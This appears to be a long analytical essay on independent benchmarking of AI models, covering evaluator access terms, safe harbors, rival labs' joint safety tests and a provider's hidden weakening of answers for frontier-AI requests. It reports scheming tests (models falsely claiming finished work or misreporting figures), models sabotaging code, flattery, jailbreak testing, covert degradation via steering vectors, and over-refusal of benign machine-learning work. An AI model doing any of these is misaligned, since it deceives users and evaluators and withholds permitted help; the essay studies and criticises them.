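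A 30-day retention rule was incompatible with that policy. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize was right to refuse, because outsiders could not have checked what happened to the stored questions, and that would have left the score of every later Claude model in doubt. The danger may have been small, since Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on customers' content. Anthropic presumably wanted the records to investigate misuse, which is a sensible aim but has little to do with a non-profit testing a model on grid puzzles.

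Artificial Analysis (2026), by contrast, chose to evaluate Fable 5 before release, in cooperation with Anthropic, and ranked it first on launch day. For a while, the public therefore had a favourable overall ranking but no verified score on the best-known test of unfamiliar problems.

The dispute ended with ARC Prize publishing scores. By late November 2026, its results table listed Fable 5 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but had no result for ARC-AGI-3. The entry gives the model's launch date, not the date of the test. ARC Prize still requires zero retention from every provider it tests, which suggests that Anthropic made an exception to the 30-day rule. The table also has scores for the next two versions, including 97.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 for Fable 5.2.

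The lasting damage was slight. But Anthropic's terms had no clause against benchmarking, and ARC Prize was not competing with anyone, yet a general rule written for other reasons still delayed an independent test. ARC Prize got an exception because it was well known and had contacts at the labs. A university group with its own secret questions would have had less chance of getting one.

Besides contracts, money and time also limit such tests. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 a run, although the September test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, ARC Prize had time to try ARC-AGI-3 at only one of two settings, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

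### Access programmes and safe harbors

Some companies run researcher-access programmes, which give selected outsiders free credits or deeper access to a model. These help with the cost but do less for independence, because the company chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues reported that the programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances.

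They proposed that companies instead make two promises to anyone who follows published rules. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise to waive any terms that forbid the research and not to sue under the US laws against unauthorised computer access and against getting around technical protections for copyrighted works. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any account suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone.

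The second promise is worth more to most evaluators, who are likelier to lose an account than to face a lawsuit.

How well a safe harbor protects researchers depends heavily on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for conventional security research in 2024, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A researcher whose findings embarrass a company has reason not to rely on its judgment of their motives. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent bodies, such as universities or a public research programme, to approve researchers in advance. Meta had already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for research on its social media data. If a company would not share that power, they wanted at least an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes.

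An early draft of the proposal led OpenAI to extend its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the scope unclear. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that receive the reports and legally protect the people who send them, and a central body that passes each report to every affected developer. A central body suits AI well because a weakness in one model often exists in others.

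Both proposals concern flaws, but capability elicitation is not always a search for flaws. A team that trains a grader to measure mathematical ability has found no flaw to report. The 2024 wording might still protect the team, since it covers research into a system's behaviour and waives conflicting terms, but the team would want the company to confirm that measuring an ability counts. Neither promise would have helped ARC Prize, because Anthropic never threatened to sue it or close its account. ARC Prize needed an exemption from the retention rule.

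### Impostors

Providers are likely to object that criminals and people trying to copy their models would claim to be researchers. If anyone could invoke a safe harbor, a distillation operation could use it to excuse its traffic, and a provider that hesitated to suspend suspicious accounts might allow real harm.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, not what they called themselves. Someone who used a model to write malware and released it would have broken the rules, and the company could still sue or report them. This is convincing for the legal promise, because a company gives up very little by agreeing not to sue people who turn out to have behaved well.

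It is less convincing for the promise about accounts, because the company has to decide within minutes whether to block someone, before anyone can review their conduct. Approval in advance handles this better. Under the proposal, each partner university would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them, so a provider could trace suspicious traffic to an institution and call someone there. An operation that depends on fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says the Chinese labs' distillation did, has little reason to apply to a programme that checks applicants' identities.

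Approval in advance has the drawback of favouring people with institutions behind them. For someone like Southen, an artist with a subscription, the realistic protection is a quick appeal to a person who can reverse the suspension. This takes the company some staff time but doesn't let any impostors in beforehand.

### Government evaluators and the European code

Governments can negotiate for access that no customer gets. In August 2024 the US institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release, and its British counterpart has similar arrangements. This access matters most for models like Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public, so outsiders could test only the screened version. But companies enter these arrangements voluntarily, and a government evaluator studies the risks its government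 cares about, so it is unlikely to check a company's claims about medical advice or legal research.

The European Union has gone further on paper. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For the most advanced models, the safety chapter asks companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies should not retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who follow rules much like those in the safe harbor proposal. They also should not train on the test questions without permission, and should not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

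This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, and it adds a right to see the model without its usual protections. It also answers part of ARC Prize's concern, though the rule against training on questions doesn't stop companies from storing them. The main weakness is that each company sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators and judges how many are adequate. The code protects evaluators whom a company has accepted and focuses on large-scale risks, so the university team with 200 test programs and an ordinary API account can't assume it applies to them.

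## When rival labs test each other's models

Bans on building competing products leave it unclear how far labs may test each other's models, and labs have mostly relied on their rivals' tolerance. Within four weeks in August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, said benchmarking could continue, and published a set of safety tests jointly with OpenAI.

### One test, three uses

A lab launching a model wants a table comparing its scores with its competitors'. Its safety staff want to know whether a fault in their own model also appears in others. Its developers want to know what a rival's model does better so they can catch up.

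The same test can serve marketing, safety and development. Suppose a lab gives 500 programming tasks to its own model and to Claude. Its own model solves 275, or 55 percent, and Claude solves 310, or 62 percent. The marketing staff publish the two percentages in a table. The safety staff search the saved transcripts for cheating, such as a model rewriting the checks on its own work. The developers sort the tasks by type and find that Claude solved 60 of the 100 tasks that involved changing several files, while their own model solved 30. The two models scored almost the same on the other 400. The developers now know to work on changes across several files, and they learned this without training on any of Claude's answers.

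The score table and the search for cheating probably don't break Anthropic's ban on building competing products, but the developers' use might. The lab sent Claude the same prompts for all three uses, so Anthropic could not tell from its logs which one the lab intended.

The ban also applies to labs that test a rival's model to decide what to build, and these labs have the best reason to be thorough. They need to know how good the model is, so they will try harder to find the prompts and tools that suit it. A lab that publishes a comparison has little reason to do this, because it gains if its rival scores badly. But labs testing for their own planning will probably keep their results private, so relaxing the ban would not by itself give the public better figures.

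### The cutoff of August 2025

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API just before OpenAI launched GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to August 1. Most of what outsiders know comes from a Wired report, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and responses to prompts about sensitive subjects, including self-harm and defamation.

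Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, made the slightly different complaint that OpenAI's technical staff had been "using our coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5", which Nulty called a direct violation of Anthropic's terms. The tool was Claude Code. OpenAI's Hannah Wong replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was "industry standard". Wong called the cutoff disappointing but said OpenAI respected the decision, and pointed out that OpenAI had not cut off Anthropic in return.

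Both companies could be right, because OpenAI may have compared Claude with GPT-5 and also used Claude Code to help build GPT-5. In the quoted statement, Nulty did not accuse OpenAI of training a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic released no usage records, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used Claude Code to write any of the software behind GPT-5 or only for comparison.

It is also unclear what access OpenAI had afterwards. Anthropic said it would allow API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse and American Bazaar took this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify.

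### Windsurf

Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the start-up Windsurf's access to its models because OpenAI might buy the company. Windsurf sold a programming tool that let users choose among several companies' models. In the spring of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion.

Windsurf did not get direct access to Claude 4 when Anthropic released it, though American Bazaar reported that the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot apparently did. Windsurf's users could still use Claude Sonnet 4 by supplying their own API keys. Windsurf also stopped offering free-plan users direct access to the older Claude 3 models.

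Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. None of Kaplan's reported reasons was a breach of the terms.

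Windsurf had lost access because OpenAI was expected to buy it, but the purchase never happened. Windsurf's executives and key staff joined Google, and the rest of the company merged with its new owner, Cognition, whose own tool, Devin, apparently had Claude 4 from the start.

A company that sells AI evaluations could face the same problem. If one lab offered to buy the evaluator, a competing lab might close the evaluator's account even though the evaluator had followed every rule. Antitrust law determines whether a provider may turn away a customer like this.

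### The joint safety tests

On August 27, less than four weeks after the cutoff, both labs published results from testing each other's models. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI reached Claude through the public API, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, that would have interrupted the tests.

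Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic soon revoked this special access in a dispute over its terms. The article seems to confuse two arrangements, since Anthropic's complaint concerned Claude Code. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

| OpenAI's test | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
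| Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for both | Perfect score for o3 |
| Answering factual questions without web access | Refused as many as 70 percent | o3 and o4-mini refused far less and made more errors |
| Refusing to give a student the full answer | Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with it | o3 and o4-mini did very well |
| Scheming in 13 invented work situations, 100 runs each | Almost the same as OpenAI's models overall | Almost the same as Claude overall |

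One situation in the scheming test gave the model an incentive to claim that it had finished an impossible programming job. In another, the model had information that reporting an accurate figure would end its research funding. OpenAI counted how often each model misbehaved and averaged the rates over the 13 situations.

Anthropic found o3 the best behaved of the four OpenAI models it tested. According to Techzine, the other three were more likely to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Claude was more cautious, but it often flattered users and sometimes agreed with their delusions.

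These tests measured how the models tend to behave more than what they can do at their best. OpenAI withheld web browsing for the factual questions because browsing makes the test almost trivial for the models. An evaluator trying to measure the models' full ability would have allowed it.

OpenAI said that it did not attempt an exact comparison, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's. For example, OpenAI reported that it had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for ones in which its own smaller models failed. In one jailbreak-resistance test, its automatic grader wrongly lowered Claude's score, and Claude matched o3 once staff accounted for the errors.

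In another case, trying to be fair put OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage. They accept an extra set of instructions from the software developer, which take priority over the user's. When OpenAI used these instructions to tell the models not to give the student the answer, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. OpenAI left those results out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent feature.

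Even a well-equipped rival may not know how to set up the other company's product, much as the Wisconsin group may not have known how to set up Oracle's in 1983. Cooperation between the tester and the developer helps, as long as the developer can't veto the results.

The exchange also gave each lab ideas. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable, including some about whistleblowing, and found it useful to study how both labs dealt with invented facts. OpenAI was learning from a competitor's model in order to improve its own. Nobody objected, because both companies had agreed to the exchange and neither was training on the other's answers.

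### The agreement that fell through

In 2026 the labs discussed a more formal arrangement, first reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

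Relying on another outlet's summary, Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies got as far as drafting contracts and then gave up for unknown reasons. Ehsan suspects the lawyers thought that showing a competitor where a model breaks would do immediate commercial harm, with only a diffuse benefit to safety. A tester would also receive answers it could use for distillation. This explanation is a plausible guess, but the same drawbacks did not stop the labs from testing each other's models in 2025. Ehsan's conclusion that such testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary is therefore too strong.

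A binding agreement might also have created legal risks that the 2025 exercise did not. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, argued that a lab would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised an alarm. Such liability would give labs reason to take warnings seriously, but also to avoid receiving them in writing.

Musk wanted the testing to happen before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that in July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review one another's models, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. In September he suggested that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies run a shared "test harness", or common set of safety tests, on one another's models. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes his comparison with "competitors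 grading your homework".

A fixed set of tests would give a rival less to copy than unrestricted access would, but it would also reveal less, because much of finding out what a model can do is trying something new after the first attempt fails. Testing before release is more useful than testing afterwards, but it shows competitors a product before customers see it. The proposed agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic excluded unreleased models.

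The two labs don't appear to have held a second joint round. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed none through July 2026. But in September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Labs can also test rivals' released models without a joint agreement, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly. In October 2025 it published a study that used more than 300,000 prompts to compare how models from four companies, including Anthropic, handle conflicts between values. In July 2026 it reported simulations with its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot (Anthropic 2026). In some case studies, models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Such testing gives readers a wider comparison than a two-company exchange, but the tester normally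 has to work with the ordinary filters in place, and the other developers cannot correct a bad set-up before the results appear.

### An exception nobody wrote down

All this testing depends on a custom. Labs let competitors benchmark their models, although their contracts with customers contain no such permission. Anthropic described the custom to Wired in August 2025, but its commercial terms do not mention benchmarking, and they forbid building competing products "except as expressly approved by Anthropic".

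A rival could argue that the statement was an express approval, since it came from the company and named the permitted purposes. But Anthropic didn't say who qualified, how much testing it would accept or how long the permission would last, which weakens the argument. A rival could also argue that it needs no exception, because measuring a model isn't building one. OpenAI's defence was similar, but it still lost its access.

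Three requests that OpenAI might make show how far the exception reaches.

Suppose OpenAI wants to run Claude on a public benchmark and publish the score beside its own model's at a launch. This is benchmarking in the ordinary sense, so Anthropic's statement covers it. The comparison may help OpenAI sell a competing product, but that is different from building one. The only real doubt is what OpenAI may do with the transcripts afterward.

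OpenAI might instead want to attack Claude's safeguards and keep the results private. Anthropic's statement covers "safety evaluations", but an exception to the competitive-use ban does not clearly lift the separate prohibition on jailbreaking. The filters would also block much of the work, which is why the labs relaxed some of them in 2025. OpenAI would have good reasons not to publish a working attack, but it would be unreasonable to keep the results from Anthropic too, because OpenAI could then use them to strengthen its own safeguards while Anthropic's stay weak.

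The hardest request to judge is a study of which scaffold gets the best programming work out of Claude. OpenAI would run the same tasks with, say, six scaffolds and compare the scores, which is plainly a benchmark. But OpenAI sells its own programming agent and could add the winning scaffold to it, so the purpose of the ban counts against allowing the study. Because the exception for benchmarking is unwritten, neither company can settle the disagreement by pointing to the terms, and in practice Anthropic decides.

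### Putting the exception in writing

A written permission could cover the score table and the private attack on safeguards while still forbidding copying. It might read:

> Any customer, including a competitor, may use the service to measure a model's abilities or test its safety, and may publish the results with enough detail for others to repeat the test. The customer may not train a model on the outputs or include them in a product. A customer that tests safeguards must register the test beforehand and report serious flaws to the provider within 14 days.

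OpenAI could then publish its table without asking what "compete" means. It could withhold an attack from the public but would have to tell Anthropic about it. It could also compare the six scaffolds, but selling the best one would fall under Anthropic's ordinary terms, because the permission covers only measurement. The ban on training would need an exemption for private graders, like the one OpenAI already gives for classifiers.

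This wording would not stop a lab from learning that Claude is better at changing several files at once. A contract cannot make developers forget that, and anyone who publishes a detailed benchmark gives every lab the same information. To keep such facts from its rivals, a provider has to restrict publication for everyone, as a DeWitt clause does.

The ban on training would be hard to enforce, since Anthropic can't inspect OpenAI's training data, but a limit on the number of exchanges with the model would help. A test with 500 tasks, 20 attempts at each task and 50 exchanges per attempt would take 500,000 exchanges, about 3 percent of the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs in 2026. A cap of a million exchanges per model would leave room for serious testing and prevent copying on that scale, though a lab could still learn something from a smaller number of well-chosen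 answers.

The labs' abandoned agreement relied on a promise not to keep data. Deleting the answers makes later copying harder, but it also destroys the evidence needed to settle a dispute over a score. Letting the tester keep the transcripts for a fixed period, perhaps six months after publication, and barring the staff who train models from seeing them would be better. The developers in the earlier example would then be unable to read Claude's transcripts, though they could still read the published scores.

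A reciprocity clause like Amazon's could get competitors to accept such terms. A lab would allow testing only by rivals that allow it in return. OpenAI remarked that it had not cut off Anthropic, and a clause like this would make such mutual access enforceable. Universities and non-profits have no models to offer in return, so they should get permission without this condition.

In the clause, the provider would also need to promise not to suspend a customer for registered testing, as in the safe harbor proposal, and to give perhaps 30 days' notice before ending the contract for any other reason. That would give an evaluator time to finish a test, although it would not have saved Windsurf's business with Anthropic.

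## Enforcing the ban by weakening the model's answers

To enforce a competitive-use ban through its contract, a provider first has to find out who is breaking it. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce its ban through the model instead, by setting up its new Claude Fable 5 to give worse help with building frontier AI models without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. A test of a secretly weakened model produces a wrong score, and an outside tester has no reliable way to notice.

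### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic disclosed the measure on page 13 of Fable 5's system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length the next day. The measure covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples were software that prepares and feeds in data for a model's first stage of training, systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of those chips.

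Anthropic based the measure partly on its contract. It wrote that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that enforcing this with safeguards would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The reasoning is sound up to a point, because weakened answers make the model less useful even to a lab that ignores the contract.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the restrictions would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. According to notes on the original card at jc-aiwiki, this traffic came mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

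Fable 5 had a separate safeguard against distillation, which was visible from the start. WinBuzzer (2026) confused the two safeguards when it reported that "suspected model-distillation requests" would now fall back visibly to another model. The hidden safeguard was aimed at engineering help, such as debugging a lab's training software. A lab that gets this help is not distilling Claude, and may never train a model on its answers.

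### Three ways to weaken an answer

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the part of the card that names the methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic introduced them with "such as", so it may have used only some of them, or others too. All three are standard techniques for making models better or easier to control.

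Prompt modification changes the text before the model reads it. For example, the provider's software could add an instruction to keep the answer general or to leave out code. The customer sees only the original prompt and the reply.

A steering vector changes a model's answers by altering its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. To make one, researchers can run the model on two sets of examples, such as expert answers and superficial ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract the expert average from the superficial one. The result is the steering vector *v*, a direction that roughly separates the two kinds of answer. While the model writes a new answer, the software replaces the activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change. With a moderate *α*, the answer stays fluent but becomes more superficial.

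Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In the best-known version, the add-on consists of two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to one of the model's large tables. A large table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers, while two thin tables of 10,000 by 8 together hold 160,000. A provider could train such an add-on on mediocre answers about one subject and switch it on only when a classifier, a program that sorts prompts by topic, flags a request.

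It is hard to weaken a model without side effects. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. With the launched version, the model showed no more signs of distress than the unmodified model did.

### The reversal

The passage drew immediate criticism. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried about academic research in particular. Fortune reported that they also said a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't.

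Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

The reasons in the original passage support restricting the help, but not hiding the restriction, because an open refusal withholds the same help. The best argument for secrecy is probably that people can learn from refusals how to avoid them. A lab that gets a refusal can reword its request until the model answers, but if it gets a mediocre answer, it may conclude that the model is mediocre. Anthropic has since found another way to discourage repeated attempts. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, it charges for refused requests in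 this category even if the model wrote nothing. A university running thousands of prompts might notice the charge, though a rich lab hardly will.

The hidden version did not last long enough to spoil many tests. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and revised the card on June 11. On June 12 it suspended all access to the model because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, but later restored access. Tests of Fable 5 on machine learning engineering from those first days are still worth repeating.

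### The rules for later Fable models

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page covering Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, shows that the restriction still applies to "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". The examples are now distributed training, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Software for the first stage of training is no longer listed. Flagged requests currently go to Opus 5 instead. Requests to extract the model's reasoning, which would be useful for distillation, are in a separate category, and no model answers them.

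The newer system cards put much less emphasis on the restriction. The introduction to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1, describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but has no equivalent of the June card's section on new safeguards, which explained the rule on frontier development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again mentions biology and cybersecurity when it explains how Fable differs from the restricted Mythos version. Mowshowitz's review of the 5.2 card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the difference in much the same way. A tester therefore also needs to check the help page and the API documentation.

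The API documentation describes the refusal category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which the commercial terms restrict, and warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger a refusal. Such refusals are unavoidable because a classifier can't determine from the text what the customer means to build. A student learning how to spread training across chips may be refused despite competing with nobody. The classifier can also miss real competitors, since a start-up building a rival to Claude Code may never mention training a model, which would leave no basis for refusing its requests.

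The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can also trigger a refusal. A benchmark task that asks the model to fix an ordinary bug could be refused if the project's files include code for training a large model.

### What a tester would measure

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 programming tasks, and the model's true success rate is 60 percent on every kind of task. Forty of the tasks involve systems used to train large models. The provider silently weakens the model on those 40, so it solves only 30 percent of them.

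The model then solves 96 of the 160 unaffected tasks and 12 of the other 40, for a total of 108, so the evaluator reports 54 percent instead of 60. The six-point drop would be easy to miss, since chance alone often moves a score on 200 tasks by three or four points. But on the 40 tasks about training systems, the model's reported ability is half its true ability, and the evaluator may write that the model is surprisingly weak in that area.

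More testing doesn't help, because running every task 20 times only reduces the random variation around the same 54 percent average. Better prompts might raise the score, but the evaluator would not know whether they had brought out more of the model's ability or just avoided triggering the classifier. The most useful warning sign would be an older model from the same provider scoring higher on those 40 tasks, though even that has innocent explanations.

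The safeguard also distorts comparisons over time. If the provider removes it from its next model, and that model is no better, the score still rises from 54 to 60 percent, and the score on training systems doubles. A reader would mistake this for rapid progress in the ability that people worried about self-improving AI watch most closely.

Anthropic's figure of 0.03 percent is low because it is an average over all its customers, most of whom never ask about training a frontier model. In the example, 40 of the evaluator's 200 tasks (20 percent) are affected, more than 600 times the average. An evaluator who studies only AI development might find nearly every prompt affected.

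Fable 5's visible safeguards show how large the difference can be. They were meant to leave more than 95 percent of sessions unaffected, according to jc-aiwiki. But Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3 percent with those switches, while Mythos 5, the same model without them, scored 88 percent. Anthropic published no Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the benchmark's central task.

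### Bounds from visible refusals

If the provider openly blocks the 40 tasks instead, the evaluator still has results for the other 160. The model solves 96 of those, so its score on all 200 would be 48 percent if it failed every blocked task and 68 percent if it solved every one. The evaluator can report that range, which includes the true figure of 60 percent.

Suppose Opus then attempts the blocked tasks and solves 18 of them. The combined score is 57 percent, which is useful to a customer who will get the same mixture of models, but Fable's own score could still be anywhere from 48 to 68 percent.

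| Treatment of the 40 tasks | Tasks solved | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 120 of 200 | 60 percent |
| Silently weakened answers | 108 of 200 | 54 percent, wrongly, as the model's own score |
| Visible refusals | 96 of the 160 answered | Between 48 and 68 percent |
| Visible switch to Opus | 114 of 200, 18 of them by Opus | 57 percent for the two models together, 48 to 68 for Fable alone |

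A 20-point range is not much use for ranking models. On training systems, the true score could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the evaluator has learned nothing. But the evaluator knows this and can tell readers, or ask the provider for access without the safeguard.

To calculate the range, the evaluator has to count the refusals correctly. Anthropic's API labels each refusal with a category and, if the customer has set up a fallback, returns the name of the model that answered. But after a conversation has fallen back once, the API can send later turns straight to the substitute for about an hour without marking a new refusal. An evaluator who counts only the refusal markers would attribute some of Opus's answers to Fable. Anthropic advises customers to also check the record of attempts attached to each response.

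### Missing results and false results

Silently weakening a model's answers can make a tester's published results false. This is usually worse for readers than a DeWitt clause that stops the tester from publishing true results, because a gap in a table at least doesn't mislead anyone about the missing product.

Silently weakening a model's answers is also worse for the tester than a DeWitt clause, under which the tester at least knows the true figures. A company that compares the weakened model with a rival's gets the wrong figures for its own decision. Repeating the test, normally the best protection against a bad one, would not expose the error, because a second team sending the same prompts would trigger the same safeguard.

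Unlike a DeWitt clause, which tends to make a product look better, silent weakening makes it look worse. This gives a provider a commercial reason not to weaken its model widely, except for abilities that alarm people. If outsiders test how much a model could speed up AI development, a low score makes the model look safer, and the provider might be happy to leave it uncorrected. Anthropic would not have been misled, because it could test Mythos 5 without Fable's safeguards, but the public could have ended up with a lower estimate of the model's ability than the company's own.

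### Keeping the help for oneself

Anthropic's safety argument for restricting this help is that a powerful model could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic admits in the June card that it is unsure how serious the risk is.

Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping the benefit for itself. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should be free to. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. But the frontier could still advance if the second-best lab used the best model to overtake its maker, or if the leading lab kept improving its model without the model's help. Howard's rule would narrow the leader's advantage, but it might not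 slow any lab down.

Mowshowitz's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger than his remedy. He cites a November 2026 METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use of its models adds to that danger, and probably adds more than the 0.03 percent of traffic it restricted would.

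The classifier flags requests by topic, so a careful lab gets the same refusal as a reckless one. Anthropic can reply, perhaps rightly, that it trusts its own safeguards more than other labs', but the classifier doesn't assess a lab's safeguards. The restriction withholds valuable help that both rivals and universities with no frontier model of their own would have wanted. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7.

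The safety argument therefore justifies refusing some requests, especially from developers who show no sign of taking precautions. It would be more convincing if careful outsiders could qualify for an exemption. Anthropic already lets vetted organizations apply for fewer restrictions in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its help page doesn't mention a similar option for frontier model development. An evaluator who wants to measure how much Fable could accelerate AI research has at least as good a claim to an exemption as a drug company, and needs only enough access to run the test.

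None of this justifies hiding the refusals. A customer who sees a refusal can report it as a mistake, as Anthropic invites people to do, or take the work to another provider, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer can do neither. Customers also lose the chance to argue about what "compete" means, because the software applies the provider's definition without telling them. A provider can weaken answers in this way even if no court would have enforced the clause.

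## Whether courts would enforce the bans

No court appears to have enforced either ban against someone who tested an AI model or trained on its outputs. American law voids a DeWitt clause in a standard sales contract with an individual, but a court might uphold one against a company or a university. The strength of copyright-law objections to competitive-use bans depends on where the provider sues and whether the defendant agreed to the terms.

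### New York v. Network Associates

Network Associates sold the McAfee antivirus program and a firewall called Gauntlet. Many of its disks, and its download page, carried a notice that opened with a reference to "rules and regulations" and barred customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without the company's consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls, including Gauntlet, although the company had apparently refused permission. When Gauntlet did badly, Network Associates protested and quoted the notice.

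New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and took Network Associates to court. CRN's *Judge* reports that Spitzer publicly said the notice infringed free speech and fair use. The argument in court was narrower. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, the notice told customers to read the licence agreement, which did not mention tests or reviews and stated that it was the whole agreement. A customer who read both could conclude that the ban came from an outside law rather than from the company.

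In January 2003 Judge Marilyn Shafer agreed that the notice could deceive customers, which was enough under New York law even if nobody had complained. She barred Network Associates from selling software with the notice and ordered it to warn the attorney general 30 days before it again restricted the publication of tests or reviews. She also ordered the company to count the copies it had sold so that the court could set a penalty. The state had asked for 50 cents a copy.

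The ruling limits DeWitt clauses much less than people sometimes suppose. Shafer did not decide whether a clearly worded contractual ban is valid, and Oracle's clause is in the licence itself, so customers would not mistake it for a law. Shafer's was also a trial court, whose rulings don't bind other judges, and Network Associates told CRN that it planned to appeal.

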